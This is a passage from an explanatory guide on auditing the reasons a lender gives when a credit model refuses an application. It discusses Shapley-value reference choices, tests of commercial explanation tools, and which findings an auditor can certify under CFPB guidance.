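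| Reference | History | Utilization | Delinquency | Inquiries | First two reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk factors (score −6) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | Delinquency, inquiries |
| The three approved kinds nearest the line (score −0.5) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | History, utilization |
| The approved kind with only a short history and high utilization (score −2) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | Delinquency, inquiries |
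| All 13 approved kinds | 1.85 | 1.85 | 1.62 | 1.35 | History, utilization |
| All 16 kinds, approved or not | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | Three-way tie |
| All applicants, each factor in one in five | 1.92 | 1.92 | 2.4 | 2 | Delinquency, inquiries |

The people nearest the line all have a delinquency and many inquiries, so the comparison with them gives both factors 0. The refused applicant differs from them only in having both a short history and high utilization, so this comparison supports a letter that names those two factors. But if risk factors are as rare as in the last row, the comparison with all applicants supports the lender's letter. The CFPB accepts both methods, so an auditor can't use its interpretation to decide which letter is right. The auditor also needs data on the lender's real applicants to do this calculation, because the mix of applicants can change the answer.

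A reference near the line has drawbacks too. Delinquency and inquiries get 0 in the second row even though the lender would have approved the applicant without them, so the letter could omit something important. Picking a single near-line reference also gives the lender almost as much freedom as before. For example, using only the next closest applicant to the line, who has a score of −2, brings back the original letter. Averaging over everyone in a band that the lender fixes in advance is safer.

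Nair and colleagues note that the approval line comes from a model fitted to limited data, so its exact position is uncertain. They add that if each refused applicant gets their own nearest reference, the lender may struggle to explain to customers why their comparisons differ. They also warn that scores from models made of decision trees can jump at the line, so that two nearly identical applicants get different decisions for no sensible reason. An auditor can look for such jumps by changing an input slightly and checking whether the score changes sharply.

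### Tests of commercial tools

Many lenders would rather buy a tool for finding the reasons for a refusal than build one. Upstart, Fiddler and H2O.ai offer or have proposed methods, but Shanklin and colleagues chose to analyze the Wells Fargo procedure, partly because those companies publish less detail about their methods. If a vendor keeps its procedure secret, an auditor can't recompute the reasons but can still test them against the lender's model.

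FinRegLab, a US research organization, tested such tools on consumer credit models in 2023 with the economists Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess. The tools included products from seven companies and open-source methods. The study judged the reasons by different criteria from those of Shanklin and colleagues, so a good result in this study does not show that a tool handles joint effects the way a lender needs. The study is now mainly of historical interest because vendors can change their methods and defaults at any time.

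Before buying a tool, a lender can test it on the two versions of the loan model, one that applies the penalty only when both the history and utilization conditions are met and one that applies it when either is. The two versions have the same Shapley values, but refused applicants need different advice under each. If the tool gives the same reasons for both, the lender needs a separate way to check which corrections would reverse a refusal.

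### What the auditor can sign

For this refusal, an auditor who has the records and can run the model could sign these findings:

- The model refused the application with a score of 3.5 against a cut-off of 0.
- The model scored both factors in the letter, and both counted against the applicant.
- The lender computed the Shapley values correctly for the reference it declared.
- Correcting utilization alone, or history alone, would have reversed the refusal. Correcting delinquency alone, or inquiries alone, would not, but correcting both would.
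- The two leading reasons change when the reference changes.

Anyone with the same access could repeat these checks and get the same results. The checks establish that the letter's reasons are true, but not that those reasons are the principal ones. That depends on whether "principal" refers to a factor's share of the gap or to the effect of correcting it, and the official interpretation doesn't specify which. A lawyer or regulator would have to decide whether leaving out utilization breaks the rule against omitting a principal reason.

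The lender could avoid most of this dispute by naming all four factors, which is within the CFPB's suggested limit. If the model had dozens of factors, the lender could combine the two leading reasons from each ranking, then check pairs of factors for penalties that correcting one factor at a time would miss. A longer letter makes each reason less prominent, so the lender still has to judge what applicants will notice. But in this case, adding "credit utilization" to the letter would have prompted the applicant to check the mistyped entry.
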